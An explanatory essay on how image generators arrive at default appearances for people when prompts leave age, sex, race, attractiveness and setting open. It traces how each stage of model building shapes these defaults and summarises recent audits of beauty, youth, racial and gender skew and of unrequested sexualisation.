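# How image generators come by their default look, and who should set it

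## What a default is and where in the making of a model it can arise

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Nano Banana. A prompt may be only a few words long, but the picture contains far more than those words mention. Much of what a viewer sees therefore comes from the model and the people who built it.

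The prompt "a portrait of a veterinarian", an example from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), specifies only an occupation and a type of picture. It leaves open the veterinarian's age, sex, skin tone and build, the attractiveness of the face, the clothes, the room, and the direction and colour of the light. It also doesn't mention an animal, though many people would expect one. A photograph cannot leave all this open as a sentence can, because a face has some age and light falls on it from somewhere.

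A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open attributes that the image must show. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out that any description of reasonable length omits a lot of visual information. They call some of these omissions unmarked defaults. For example, hardly anyone writes that the people in a scene are wearing clothes, because readers assume it. Readers fill in other details differently depending on where they live, such as the food in "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet". Adding words to a prompt leaves fewer attributes open but doesn't settle them all. "A fifty-year-old veterinarian in green scrubs" doesn't specify the person's skin tone or hairstyle, or the room they are in.

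### From random noise to a picture

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has three intensities per pixel, or about three million numbers. Most leading generators start from a list of random numbers, which would look like television static on a screen, and change it in small steps until it becomes a picture.

Holderrieth and Erives (2025), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, set out how this works. During training, the developers take a photograph with its caption and mix it with random noise in some random proportion. They then adjust a neural network so that, given the mixture, the proportion and the caption, it predicts the direction that leads from the noise towards the photograph. After a vast number of repetitions, the network also gives usable directions for static that never had a photograph in it. To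 make a new picture, the computer draws fresh noise X₀ and repeats one small update:

X(t + h) = X(t) + h · u(X(t), t, prompt)

Here u is the direction the network predicts, h is the step size, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished picture). A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers before the first step. Most models work on a compressed version of the image to save computation, and a decoder expands the result at the end.

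A diffusion model starts from random noise and settles the attributes the prompt leaves open, such as the veterinarian's age, as it removes that noise. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) suggests that layout and light settle earlier than clothing and hair. The same prompt yields a different veterinarian when the model starts from different noise.

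For a given prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over images, written p(image | prompt) and read as "the probability of an image, given the prompt". Each request draws one sample from it. Holderrieth and Erives use dogs as an example, since no single picture of a dog is the best one and many would do. Training aims to make p(image | prompt) match the range of pictures that had such a caption in the training data. If the captions mentioned only a veterinarian, the model learns to associate that word with the ages and rooms shown in those pictures.

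### Defaults as distributions

A default is what a model tends to produce for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. Put formally, for an attribute such as age and a possible value v:

P(age = v | prompt) = the sum of p(image | prompt) over all images in which the veterinarian's age is v

A default is a distribution over many images, so one picture of a young veterinarian does not reveal it, just as one throw does not reveal a loaded die. Because nobody can sum over all possible images, researchers estimate it by generating a few hundred and counting how often a trait appears.

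People often confuse the most common output, the spread of outputs and the output that someone considers right. Three invented models show how much these can differ. The figures are the share of each model's veterinarian portraits in each age group.

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Most common | Spread (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 15% | 5% | Young | 0.56 |
| Model B | 40% | 30% | 30% | Young | 0.99 |
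| Model C | 5% | 15% | 80% | Old | 0.56 |

Models A and B have the same most common output, but B often produces older veterinarians and A rarely does. Models A and C have the same spread but opposite tendencies. The last column is normalised entropy, which *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) uses to measure the diversity of generated images. It is the Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v), divided by log₂ of the number of possible values. It is 0 if every image shows the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. The score depends on how the categories are defined. Adding a fourth age band that model A never produces lowers A's score from 0.56 to 0.44, even though its images are the same.

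To judge from these numbers which model has the ages right, one needs a reference population, meaning the real or ideal distribution to compare the outputs with. It could be the age structure of working veterinarians in some country, or equal shares for every age band, and choosing between them is not a technical decision. Hutchinson and colleagues describe two further ideals. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of images that covers the possible readings of the prompt. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as vague as the text, for instance by turning the figure away from the viewer or drawing a stick figure, though either would be unusual in a portrait.

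Counting one attribute at a time can also mislead. Suppose half the veterinarians a model draws are women and half are old, but all the women are young and all the men are old. Gender and age each look balanced, and only counting them together shows that older women are missing.

Other papers use similar terms in different senses. Rassin and colleagues speak of "default behavior" only where a model consistently produces the same value, which would leave out model B. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) study nearly identical pictures that Midjourney returns for unrelated prompts whose terms it does not recognise, such as "pagpag", Tagalog for a dish of scavenged leftovers. Their term concerns one picture shared by many prompts, whereas a default here concerns many pictures made from one prompt. *Hallucination as an Upper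 Bound* (2025) proposes "attribute hallucination" for any attribute in the image that the prompt does not imply, and gives the example of "a doctor" who consistently comes out as a man in a white coat. The label suggests an error, which seems too strong, since a photograph of a doctor has to show some clothing. One can reasonably object to getting the same attributes consistently.

### Models that score pictures

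Several steps in making a generator rely on a separate model that takes a picture and returns a number. Many such models build on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks, one that converts an image into a list of numbers and one that converts a text into a list of the same length. Such a list is called an embedding, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions.

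Training went through the pairs in batches of 32,768. It pulled each image's embedding towards that of its own text and pushed it away from those of all the other texts in the batch, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong pairings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A photograph of a veterinarian should therefore end up closer to the words "a portrait of a veterinarian" than to "a bowl of soup". Its embedding can also carry anything else that helped to match pictures with web text, quite possibly including the sitter's age and the style of the lighting, and a scoring model built on CLIP can use any of it.

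An aesthetic scorer predicts how much people would like an image, without taking the prompt into account. The best-known one comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP, so its score is essentially a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding.

A preference model has people's choices as its training material. Raters see two or more generated images for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, or rank them. The model learns a function that *Naïve PAINE* (2026) writes as S = φ(prompt, image), one number for the two together. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are widely used examples. A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, also use:

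P(a rater prefers image A to image B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two images have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring image to about 73%. Bai and colleagues fit this rule with separate weights for each user. Preference models usually pool everyone's choices, so the difference between a rater who likes weathered faces and one who likes smooth faces is lost in the average.

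A "reward model" is any model whose score is used to select or improve images. The term includes aesthetic scorers, preference models, and plain CLIP similarity when it is used to check whether an image fits its prompt.

When a prompt asks for "an exhausted old veterinarian under a strip light", a preference model can reward a picture that shows this. An aesthetic scorer rates the picture without using the prompt, so it may give the same picture a low score. The two differ less when the prompt is "a portrait of a veterinarian". A young face by a window and an old one under a strip light both fit that prompt, so the preference model's scores depend mostly on what raters tended to like.

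### The production line

An image generator is built and run in eight stages: collecting images, filtering, captioning, base training, fine-tuning, preference tuning, prompt rewriting and sampling. This order is simplified. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes seven rounds of filtering spread throughout training. At each stage, someone makes decisions that can shift p(image | prompt).

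Developers first collect pictures with accompanying text. *Lens* (2026), which presents a generator with low training costs, lists public photographs, private collections and machine-made images among its sources. The developers choose the sources, but photographers and website owners have already decided which pictures to show.

Filtering then removes much of the collected data. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes another efficient generator, reports cutting roughly 10 billion image-text pairs to about 1.3 billion. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a fully open training recipe, drops every picture that the aesthetic scorer ArtiMuse rates below 60. The LLaDA-Image team sets that threshold, and the people who built the scorer strongly influence which pictures pass.

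Text from the web is often a poor description of the image next to it, so many teams have a vision-language model write new captions. *Lens* uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for this. The developers tell the captioning model what a caption should mention. If captions leave out an attribute, it is harder to control with a prompt later and more likely to appear in images when the user hasn't asked for it.

Base training fits the network to the collection of captioned images and produces the base model. At this stage, the developers set how often each part of the collection is used, but nobody chooses what a face or a room will look like by default.

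In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, more select set of images. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes much stricter quality standards for this stage than for base training, including minimum scores for aesthetics, composition and subject clarity. Whoever chooses the images or, as in this case, writes the scoring rules has the power to shape the default.

Preference tuning trains the generator further towards images that people, or a preference model, rate higher. The raters' taste influences the generator's defaults, but the developers choose the raters, the reward model and the prompts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to keep only training prompts that are in fluent English and have enough visual detail for a vivid image. "A portrait of a veterinarian" might well be rejected. The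 defaults for that prompt would then change only as a side effect of tuning on more detailed prompts.

In many products a language model expands the user's request before the image model receives it. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) describes a separately trained rewriter, for which people helped to select the best of several candidate rewrites. The company that runs the product decides what the rewriter should add. For the user, the distribution becomes

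p(image | request) = Σ q(rewrite | request) · p(image | rewrite)

where q is the rewriter's own distribution over possible expansions. If the veterinarian turns into "a smiling young woman in a sunlit clinic" on the way, the image model has much less to fill in, and that part of the default comes from the language model. The same image model behind two different rewriters can have two different defaults.

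Sampling, the process that turns noise into a picture, has its own settings. The main one is the guidance scale w. At each step the network predicts one direction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them as (1 − w) · u(no prompt) + w · u(prompt). When w is above 1, the result overshoots in the direction of the prompt. The pictures then match the prompt better, but they no longer necessarily follow the distribution that training aimed at, as Holderrieth and Erives note. According to them, nearly all AI images people see relied heavily on values of 4 or more. A service may also generate several candidates and show only the one that a reward model scores highest. Companies usually fix such settings in their apps, but anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine can change them.

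## What current models show when appearance and setting are left open

Hardly anyone says in a prompt how good-looking a person should be, so attractiveness is nearly always a default. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, measured it in 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They gave every generator the prompt "Generate an image of a [demographic] [sex] [career]", with an instruction to show the full face turned towards the camera. The team filled the slots with 14 racial, ethnic and national terms, two sexes and eight occupations, and asked for five images of each combination, or 1,120 per generator. Further prompts left out one of the slots, and no prompt mentioned beauty. The team compared the resulting 51,300 usable faces with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections.

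### How attractive the faces are

Three neural networks scored every face for attractiveness. One was trained on SCUT-FBP5500, a set of Asian and White faces rated by people in China, and another on MEBeauty, a multi-ethnic set. The third was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "attractive". Alvero and colleagues used this third network only as a cross-check because it was not built specifically to rate looks.

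The attractiveness gap is the average score of the generated faces minus the average score of the photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Averaged over the 27 generators, the gap was 1.23 standard deviations with the SCUT scorer, 0.94 with MEBeauty and 0.43 with CelebA. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average generated face would score higher than roughly nine in ten photographs at a gap of 1.23, and higher than two in three at a gap of 0.43.

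The gap varies widely between generators. On the SCUT scorer, Playground 2.5, a model from 2024, had a gap of 2.25, while xAI's Grok Image had none (−0.04). Nine systems on consumer platforms averaged 0.72, against 1.49 for 18 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The choice of scorer matters almost as much as the choice of generator. NVIDIA's Sana had one of the largest gaps on SCUT (2.14) but almost none on MEBeauty (0.10).

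The result also depends on which real people the generated faces are compared with. Generated faces scored higher for attractiveness than the standardised portraits in the Chicago Face Database, by an average of 1.98 on SCUT and 1.08 on MEBeauty. The average gap was only 0.06 and 0.02 when they were compared with the photographs in the MEBeauty set itself, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers assembled that set to study facial beauty, so it may well contain more good-looking people than the general population.

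In addition to using software, Alvero and colleagues recruited 550 US adults to rate 760 generated faces and 614 photographs from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per image. The raters saw only an oval cut-out of each face, without hair, clothes or background. Photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) to 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5), and every difference remained significant after correcting for the 23 comparisons. The effect held for both male and female faces. Men who reported being attracted to women rated generated men 0.85 points higher than photographed men, so sexual attraction alone does not explain the effect.

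For a more demanding comparison, the team scored 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The professionals scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average generated face on SCUT and 0.60 above it on MEBeauty, but 23% of generated faces scored above the median professional, as did 37% of those from prompts for women. These percentages come only from the automated scorers. MEBeauty rates generated women almost a full standard deviation higher than generated men, whereas SCUT rates the men slightly higher, so the 37% may depend heavily on the choice of scorer.

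### Software and people disagree about newer models

Judging by the automated scores alone, generators seem to be growing more realistic, and the companies seem to have toned down the beauty of their images. The average gap over the three scorers fell from 0.88 in Midjourney v6 to 0.77 in v7 and 0.36 in v8, and from 1.15 in OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 to 0.65 in GPT Image 2.

The human raters did not see the same change. Their gap for Midjourney rose from 0.97 points to 1.57 and then 1.62, and for OpenAI it fell only from 2.06 to 1.81. The table gives separate scores for these models and three others. The scorer columns are in standard deviations, and the human column is in points on the 7-point scale.

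| Generator | SCUT | MEBeauty | CelebA | Human raters | Images rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 33 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.57 | 20 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.45 | 0.68 | −0.05 | 1.62 | 59 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 2.06 | 37 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 1.81 | 29 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.15 | −1.41 | −0.30 | 0.37 | 49 |
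| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 26 |
| Playground 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 0.90 | 1.48 | 58 |

Alvero and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that scorers trained on real photographs may miss whatever makes the newest synthetic faces appealing to people. This is plausible, since a network trained only on photographs could not have learned how people react to features such as unusually even skin texture.

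The separate columns show that most of the apparent decline in OpenAI's gap comes from the two scorers that agree least with the human raters, so part of it may be scorer error. Across individual images, the correlation with the raters was 0.61 for MEBeauty, 0.51 for CelebA and 0.48 for SCUT, which missed the minimum of 0.50 that the team had set in advance. On MEBeauty, OpenAI's gap hardly changed, from 1.24 to 1.15. But MEBeauty isn't a reliable substitute for human raters either. It scored Nano Banana Pro far below the photographs, while the raters scored it slightly above them.

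Software can also overrate faces. Stable Diffusion 3 had a large gap on SCUT and MEBeauty, yet people liked its faces least of the 23. Perhaps they noticed small deformities that the scorers did not detect.

Sampling may also explain part of the conflict. The automated averages use well over a thousand images per generator, while the human averages use a few dozen. People rated only 20 images from Midjourney v7, so its average depends partly on which ethnicities and occupations were included. The rise from v6 to v8 is probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps in human ratings do not overlap. OpenAI's small drop is within the margin of error. Alvero and colleagues trust the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, and that seems right.

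Outside audits cannot show why the scores changed between releases, because a new version usually comes with new training data, filtering, preference tuning and architecture all at once.

### Attractiveness by race and nationality

A prompt that names an ethnicity still leaves attractiveness open, and generators fill it in differently for different groups. Averaged over all generators and scorers, faces from prompts for White people scored highest. Those from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people scored lowest, with Nigerian faces last. On SCUT and MEBeauty, White faces outscored both Black and Nigerian ones in all 27 generators. The top group varied by scorer, with White faces first on SCUT and Korean faces first on MEBeauty, but the bottom three groups were the same on all three scorers.

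National labels gave different results from the broader labels that include them. Nigerian faces scored below Black ones, Mexican below Hispanic or Latino, and Indian below South Asian, but Korean faces scored above East Asian ones on both main scorers.

The scorers are somewhat biased toward White faces, but the gap was larger in generated images than in photographs. On SCUT's own scale, White people scored 0.23 points higher than Black people in photographs and 0.61 points higher in generated images. The gaps were 0.38 and 0.74 for MEBeauty, and 0.03 and 0.17 for CelebA. Alvero and colleagues also compared generated and photographed faces within each group, which cancels any fixed bonus that a scorer gives to one group. The increase from photographed to generated faces was larger for White faces than for Black faces, by 0.73 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.69 on MEBeauty. This check would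 not detect a scorer that responds more strongly to the same polish when the face is White.

Differences in measurable features explain little of the gap on the two main scorers. Adjusting for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat, blur and 38 other attributes, such as hair and make-up, left 77% of the White–Black gap on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty. The gap vanished on CelebA, but there the same network produces both the attributes and the attractiveness score, so the adjustment may have removed the gap without explaining it.

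The racial gap in attractiveness can widen even as the overall gap narrows. Between FLUX.1 dev and FLUX.2, two Black Forest Labs models, the overall gap on SCUT fell from 1.28 to 0.71 standard deviations, while the White–Black difference rose from 0.50 to 1.09 points on SCUT and from 0.48 to 1.59 on MEBeauty.

### Age, sex and skin tone

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested whom image generators draw when the prompt doesn't describe the person. He used four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". In late January 2026, he ran each prompt 400 times on each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He then used the open-source program DeepFace to estimate age, sex and race in all 3,200 pictures.

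The two products have opposite defaults for sex. Google's model drew women in 93.7% of images, and OpenAI's drew men in 70.6%. The wording of the prompt made little difference to Google's results but a large difference to OpenAI's. OpenAI's model, GPT Image 1.5, drew men for 99.2% of the "human being" prompts and 63.7% of the "person" prompts, but women for 72.5% of the "someone" prompts. An auditor who tried only one of these phrases could have reported either a male or a female default, depending on the phrase.

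The two products were much closer on race and age. DeepFace classified about 96% of the people from each as White. It classified nobody in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, while in OpenAI's it classified 38 people as Black and six as Asian. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Google and 31.7 for OpenAI, and both produced hardly any children or old people.

Skin tone is harder to measure, because warm light or make-up changes the colour of the pixels. Balestri corrected each image for its lighting, left out eyes, brows and lips, and matched the remaining skin to standard colour scales. Nearly 90% of the people OpenAI's model drew fell into the two palest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology. The people Google's model drew ranged more widely, with many in the third and fourth types. Make-up may explain some of that difference. Google's model drew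 mostly women, and Balestri noticed that women often had blush on their cheeks, which the method measures as darker skin.

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from Western developers and four from Chinese developers. They collected 1,000 faces from each model using the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and compared them with United Nations population figures. They classified the faces with FairFace, which they had first checked on generated faces of known age, sex and race.

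| Model | Developer group | Women | Under 40 | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | Western | 3% | 92% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17% | 97% | 14% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Western | 36% | 79% | 9% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 13% | 82% | 20% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47% | 98% | 20% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82% | 95% | 0.1% |
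| World population | | 50% | 63% | 17% |

The only bias common to all eight models is towards youth. The world figure of 63% includes children, who are rare in most of the images, so the bias towards young adults is stronger than the table suggests. In six models, more than 80% of the faces were of people aged 20 to 39. SANA's output was younger still, with over 60% of it showing White girls and young women whose age the classifier put between 10 and 19. The bias towards youth remained when Wei and colleagues compared the images with regional populations, using the United States and Europe for the Western models and China for the Chinese ones.

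Racial skew depends more on the model and the reference population. Proteus, SANA and Kolors drew White people in more than 80% of images, while about 90% of Hunyuan-DiT's faces were Asian. The Western models looked less skewed when compared with the American and European populations than with the world's. But most of the Chinese models drew fewer Asian faces than either the Chinese population or their likely users would suggest. Prompting in Chinese did not fix this, and in three of the four models it raised the share of White faces. In Kolors, it also cut the share of women from 46.2% to 0.3%, although the Chinese prompt was gender-neutral.

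Wei and colleagues conclude that the individual model matters more than the region it comes from, partly because the averages of the two regional groups are close. The Western models average 38% women and the Chinese models 47%. But averages of very different models tend to be close anyway, and single models range from 3% to 95% in the Western group and from 13% to 82% in the Chinese group. Four models per group are also too few to say much about a region. The table supports the weaker claim that a user cannot predict which sex to expect from where the developer is based.

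In several models, young Black women are rarer than you would expect from the separate columns of the table. Among the 1,000 faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 97% were young, 17% were women and 14% were Black. If these traits were independent, about 23 faces would show young Black women, but only six did. Across the eight models, young Black women made up 1.3% of faces, compared with an expected 5.3% of the world's population. Wan2.1 was the exception at 6.4%. Old people of either sex were rarer still in most ethnic groups.

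These results are all for portraits with no stated mood. Adding the word "angry" cut the share of people aged 20 to 39 from 80% to 40% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%. "Disgusted" raised the share of White faces from 49% to 81%. An attractiveness classifier placed 3.4% of the neutral faces in its lowest class and 46% of the disgusted ones. It placed only 16% of the neutral faces in its highest class. This does not conflict with the audit by Alvero and colleagues, because Wei and colleagues did not compare the attractiveness of their faces with that of photographs.

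### Body type

Audits of portraits miss most of the body. A team led by Delaney Thibodeau, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Toronto, instead coded 300 images of athletes and people in general from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. According to the university's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body*, the athletes were far more likely than the others to have very low body fat and sharply defined muscles. When prompts used the word "athlete" without specifying a sex, 90% of the images showed a man.

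Women more often wore revealing clothes such as bathing suits and were more often blond, young and pretty, while men were more often shirtless, hairy and extremely muscular. None of the 300 images showed a visible disability.

Most people would expect athletes to be lean, so prompts that don't specify an athlete are more informative. University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes* reports on 120 images that Thibodeau's team made on three platforms with the prompt "a full-body portrait photo image of a female" and its male counterpart. The women were overwhelmingly thin, and the people of both sexes were overwhelmingly young and White. More than 90% of the images showed people with neat, shiny hair, unblemished skin and symmetrical features. None showed a woman over 40 or a bald man.

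The sample of 120 images is small. If half of them showed women, a generator that depicted women over 40 in 2% of its images of women would still have about a 30% chance of producing none in those 60. Even 2% would be far below their share of any adult population. With only about 20 images per platform and prompt, the sample is also too small to tell whether one of the three platforms draws noticeably heavier people than the others. *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026) describes the bodies as "likely impossible", but the counts of hair, skin and muscle support only the weaker claim that they are idealised.

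### Youth and sexualisation without a request

Generators also add sexual content that nobody requested. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,496 prompts about a man, a woman or a non-binary person with some trait of appearance, such as "a man with a hooked nose". They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, whose developers trained it only on images marked safe for work. For each prompt, each model generated one image from the original wording and one from a longer description written by a language model, for a total of 5,984 images.

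Sixty women and non-binary people aged 20 to 35, all regular social media users living in Britain, then rated 1,200 of the images, with three raters per image. On a six-point scale from safe for work to not safe for work, 22% of the ratings fell in the half closer to not safe for work. Raters judged 74% of the people pictured to be between 18 and 34, and another 2.4% to be under 18. They matched 86.5% to the three lightest Fitzpatrick skin types.

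These figures do not strictly measure defaults, because the prompts named traits of appearance, half of the images came from descriptions that a language model had embellished, and every prompt specified a full-length picture. The study also does not compare the images with photographs. It does show that models add nudity or sexual emphasis to requests for a nose or a hairstyle, and that training on images labelled safe does not prevent this. The raters agreed only moderately on what counted as sexualised, but much more on age and skin tone.

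Prompts with unflattering traits, such as frizzy hair or a wide nose, led to more sexualised images than neutral prompts did, most clearly for women. Dinkar and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to objectify features that people regard as ugly. Their data do not show why it happens, but long lists of body parts may resemble the captions of sexual pictures. They also found that images of non-binary people from unflattering prompts looked younger than images of women.

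The models did not always produce unfashionable features when asked. Some of the men "with deep wrinkles" had no visible wrinkles, and the women "with narrow lips" arguably had full ones. But the ratings did not support Dinkar and colleagues' expectation that models would resist unflattering traits in general. Images of women generated from unflattering prompts matched their descriptions best of all.

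### Place, wealth, light and style

Audits of faces provide little evidence about setting. The raters in the study by Alvero and colleagues, for example, saw no background. Most of the evidence on setting in these studies is indirect or informal.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, specified the setting but not the person. They wrote 3,217 prompts such as "a person at the casino" or "a person is mowing the lawn" and had five open models draw each one 200 times, with small changes in wording such as "a friend" for "a person". After removing pictures without people or with both men and women, they had about 2.3 million left.

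Women appeared in about 88% of baby care images and 85% of craft images, but in only 3% of mowing images and 8% of car maintenance images. Across the 737 places tested, from cockpits to tearooms, men outnumbered women. The sex a model defaults to therefore changes with the setting, and percentages from plain portraits cannot be assumed to hold for a street or a kitchen. The study does not measure which places a model depicts when the prompt names only a person.

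Dinkar and colleagues asked raters to guess the social class of the people in the pictures. The raters most often chose "middle" (40%) or the step below it (29%), and rated women from neutral prompts somewhat higher than men. Agreement between raters was very low, so these ratings are weak evidence for any default level of wealth, and they don't support the idea that models place everyone in luxury.

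Balestri noticed by eye that men appeared in flat, cool or high-contrast light more often than women, and that this made their skin measure paler, but he did not count how often it happened. If the pattern is real, a model's default light varies with the sex of the person, and an audit that ignores light will record differences in lighting as differences in skin tone.

Simonen and colleagues studied the pictures Midjourney falls back on when it cannot interpret a prompt. They entered 130 prompts that the model had probably not learned, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They set the option that controls Midjourney's artistic flair to zero, but many of the ten images that recurred were still painterly or surreal. One showed a woman wearing a bird as a hat, and the main motifs across the set were women, birds, clouds and flowers.

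These fallback images do not show how Midjourney represents a typical picture. When Simonen and colleagues put the unknown words into longer prompts with familiar ones, the familiar words dominated and the fallback images disappeared. The near-identical pictures also depended on starting from the same random noise. Different noise produced pictures that shared only some of the motifs.

To see whether ordinary users run into fallback images, the team collected 757,728 images that people had made on Midjourney with prompts of up to 25 characters between July 2022 and March 2025, before version 7. They grouped images with similar CLIP embeddings and discarded groups whose prompts shared words or meaning. The remaining 4,715 groups contained just under 5% of the images. That figure depends on the prompt limit and the team's similarity settings, so it doesn't estimate how often fallback images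 occur on Midjourney as a whole.

Users do not always notice that a model has ignored part of a prompt. In a small survey by the same team, 48 people saw a picture beside a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head. The team had generated the picture with a nonsense word in place of "raven", and it only vaguely suggested a bird. Participants still rated their satisfaction with it at 4.9 out of 7 on average, slightly higher than the 4.6 they gave a different picture that was made from the prompt shown.

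## Training images, safety filters and captions

Some of the youth and polish that audits find in generated people was already in the training photographs. Many of these come from the web, where shops show clothes on hired models, stock agencies sell pictures of cheerful office workers, photographers post their best work, and news sites run pictures of celebrities. Before an AI developer collects such a picture, someone has chosen the person, the lighting and the best of many shots, and has often retouched the result.

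The text attached to web pictures shows some of this. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) quotes a caption from Stable Diffusion's training data that reads like a stock agency's catalogue, "Muscular bearded athlete drinks water after good workout session in city park". Retouching is harder to count because captions rarely mention it.

### Who appears in web images

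LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million images with their web captions, is one of the few large collections that outsiders can examine. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues ran person-detection software on the 376 million image-caption pairs they could still download. About 29% of the images showed people large enough to classify, 200 million people in all.

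The software labelled 42% of these people as men and 35% as women. It labelled 28% as White, about four times the share it labelled as Black, the next largest group. It found no clear sign of race in more than half of cases, so White people made up over half of those it classified by race. These labels are rough, but two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the software.

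About 55% of the people were men, excluding unclear cases. That imbalance cannot by itself explain generators that draw 3% or 95% women, so something later in the process must have a much larger effect.

The LAION-400M labels do not cover age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and the film database IMDb. Women were younger than men on every platform. The team knew the true ages of many of the celebrities pictured, so make-up and misjudged faces cannot explain the gap. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures and 5.4 years younger in a set of celebrity pictures from Google. The most common age for women was in the twenties in both sets, while for men it was 40 on IMDb and 50 on Google. US census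 figures show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

These are not the training sets of any particular generator, but a web crawl gathers pictures from similar sites. They explain the youth of generated women better than that of generated men. A model that copied celebrity pictures would draw many middle-aged men, but most current generators draw young adults of both sexes.

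### Safety filters

Developers also remove pictures for safety, which can change who appears in the ones that remain. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022. OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, which also led to many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't break any rules.

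To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

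Those percentages look too small to explain the change in CEOs. If the two words had been equally common before, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 48%. The filters may have removed female executives at a much higher rate than other women, or the model may have amplified a small change. OpenAI gives no counts for the prompt and may have picked a striking example.

The company's remedy was to give some of the surviving images more weight in training. Suppose half of a collection shows cats and half shows dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are then a third of what remains, and counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. With real images nobody has to name the categories. OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the full or the filtered collection, and set

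weight = P(full collection | image) / P(filtered collection | image)

If the classifier estimates an 80% chance that an image came from the full collection, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier crude so it would detect the broad kinds of image that had become rarer, not learn the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the words "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original frequency, and the model behaved more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

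Reweighting can only undo the filter's effect, so the model still draws mostly male CEOs, as the unfiltered model did. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

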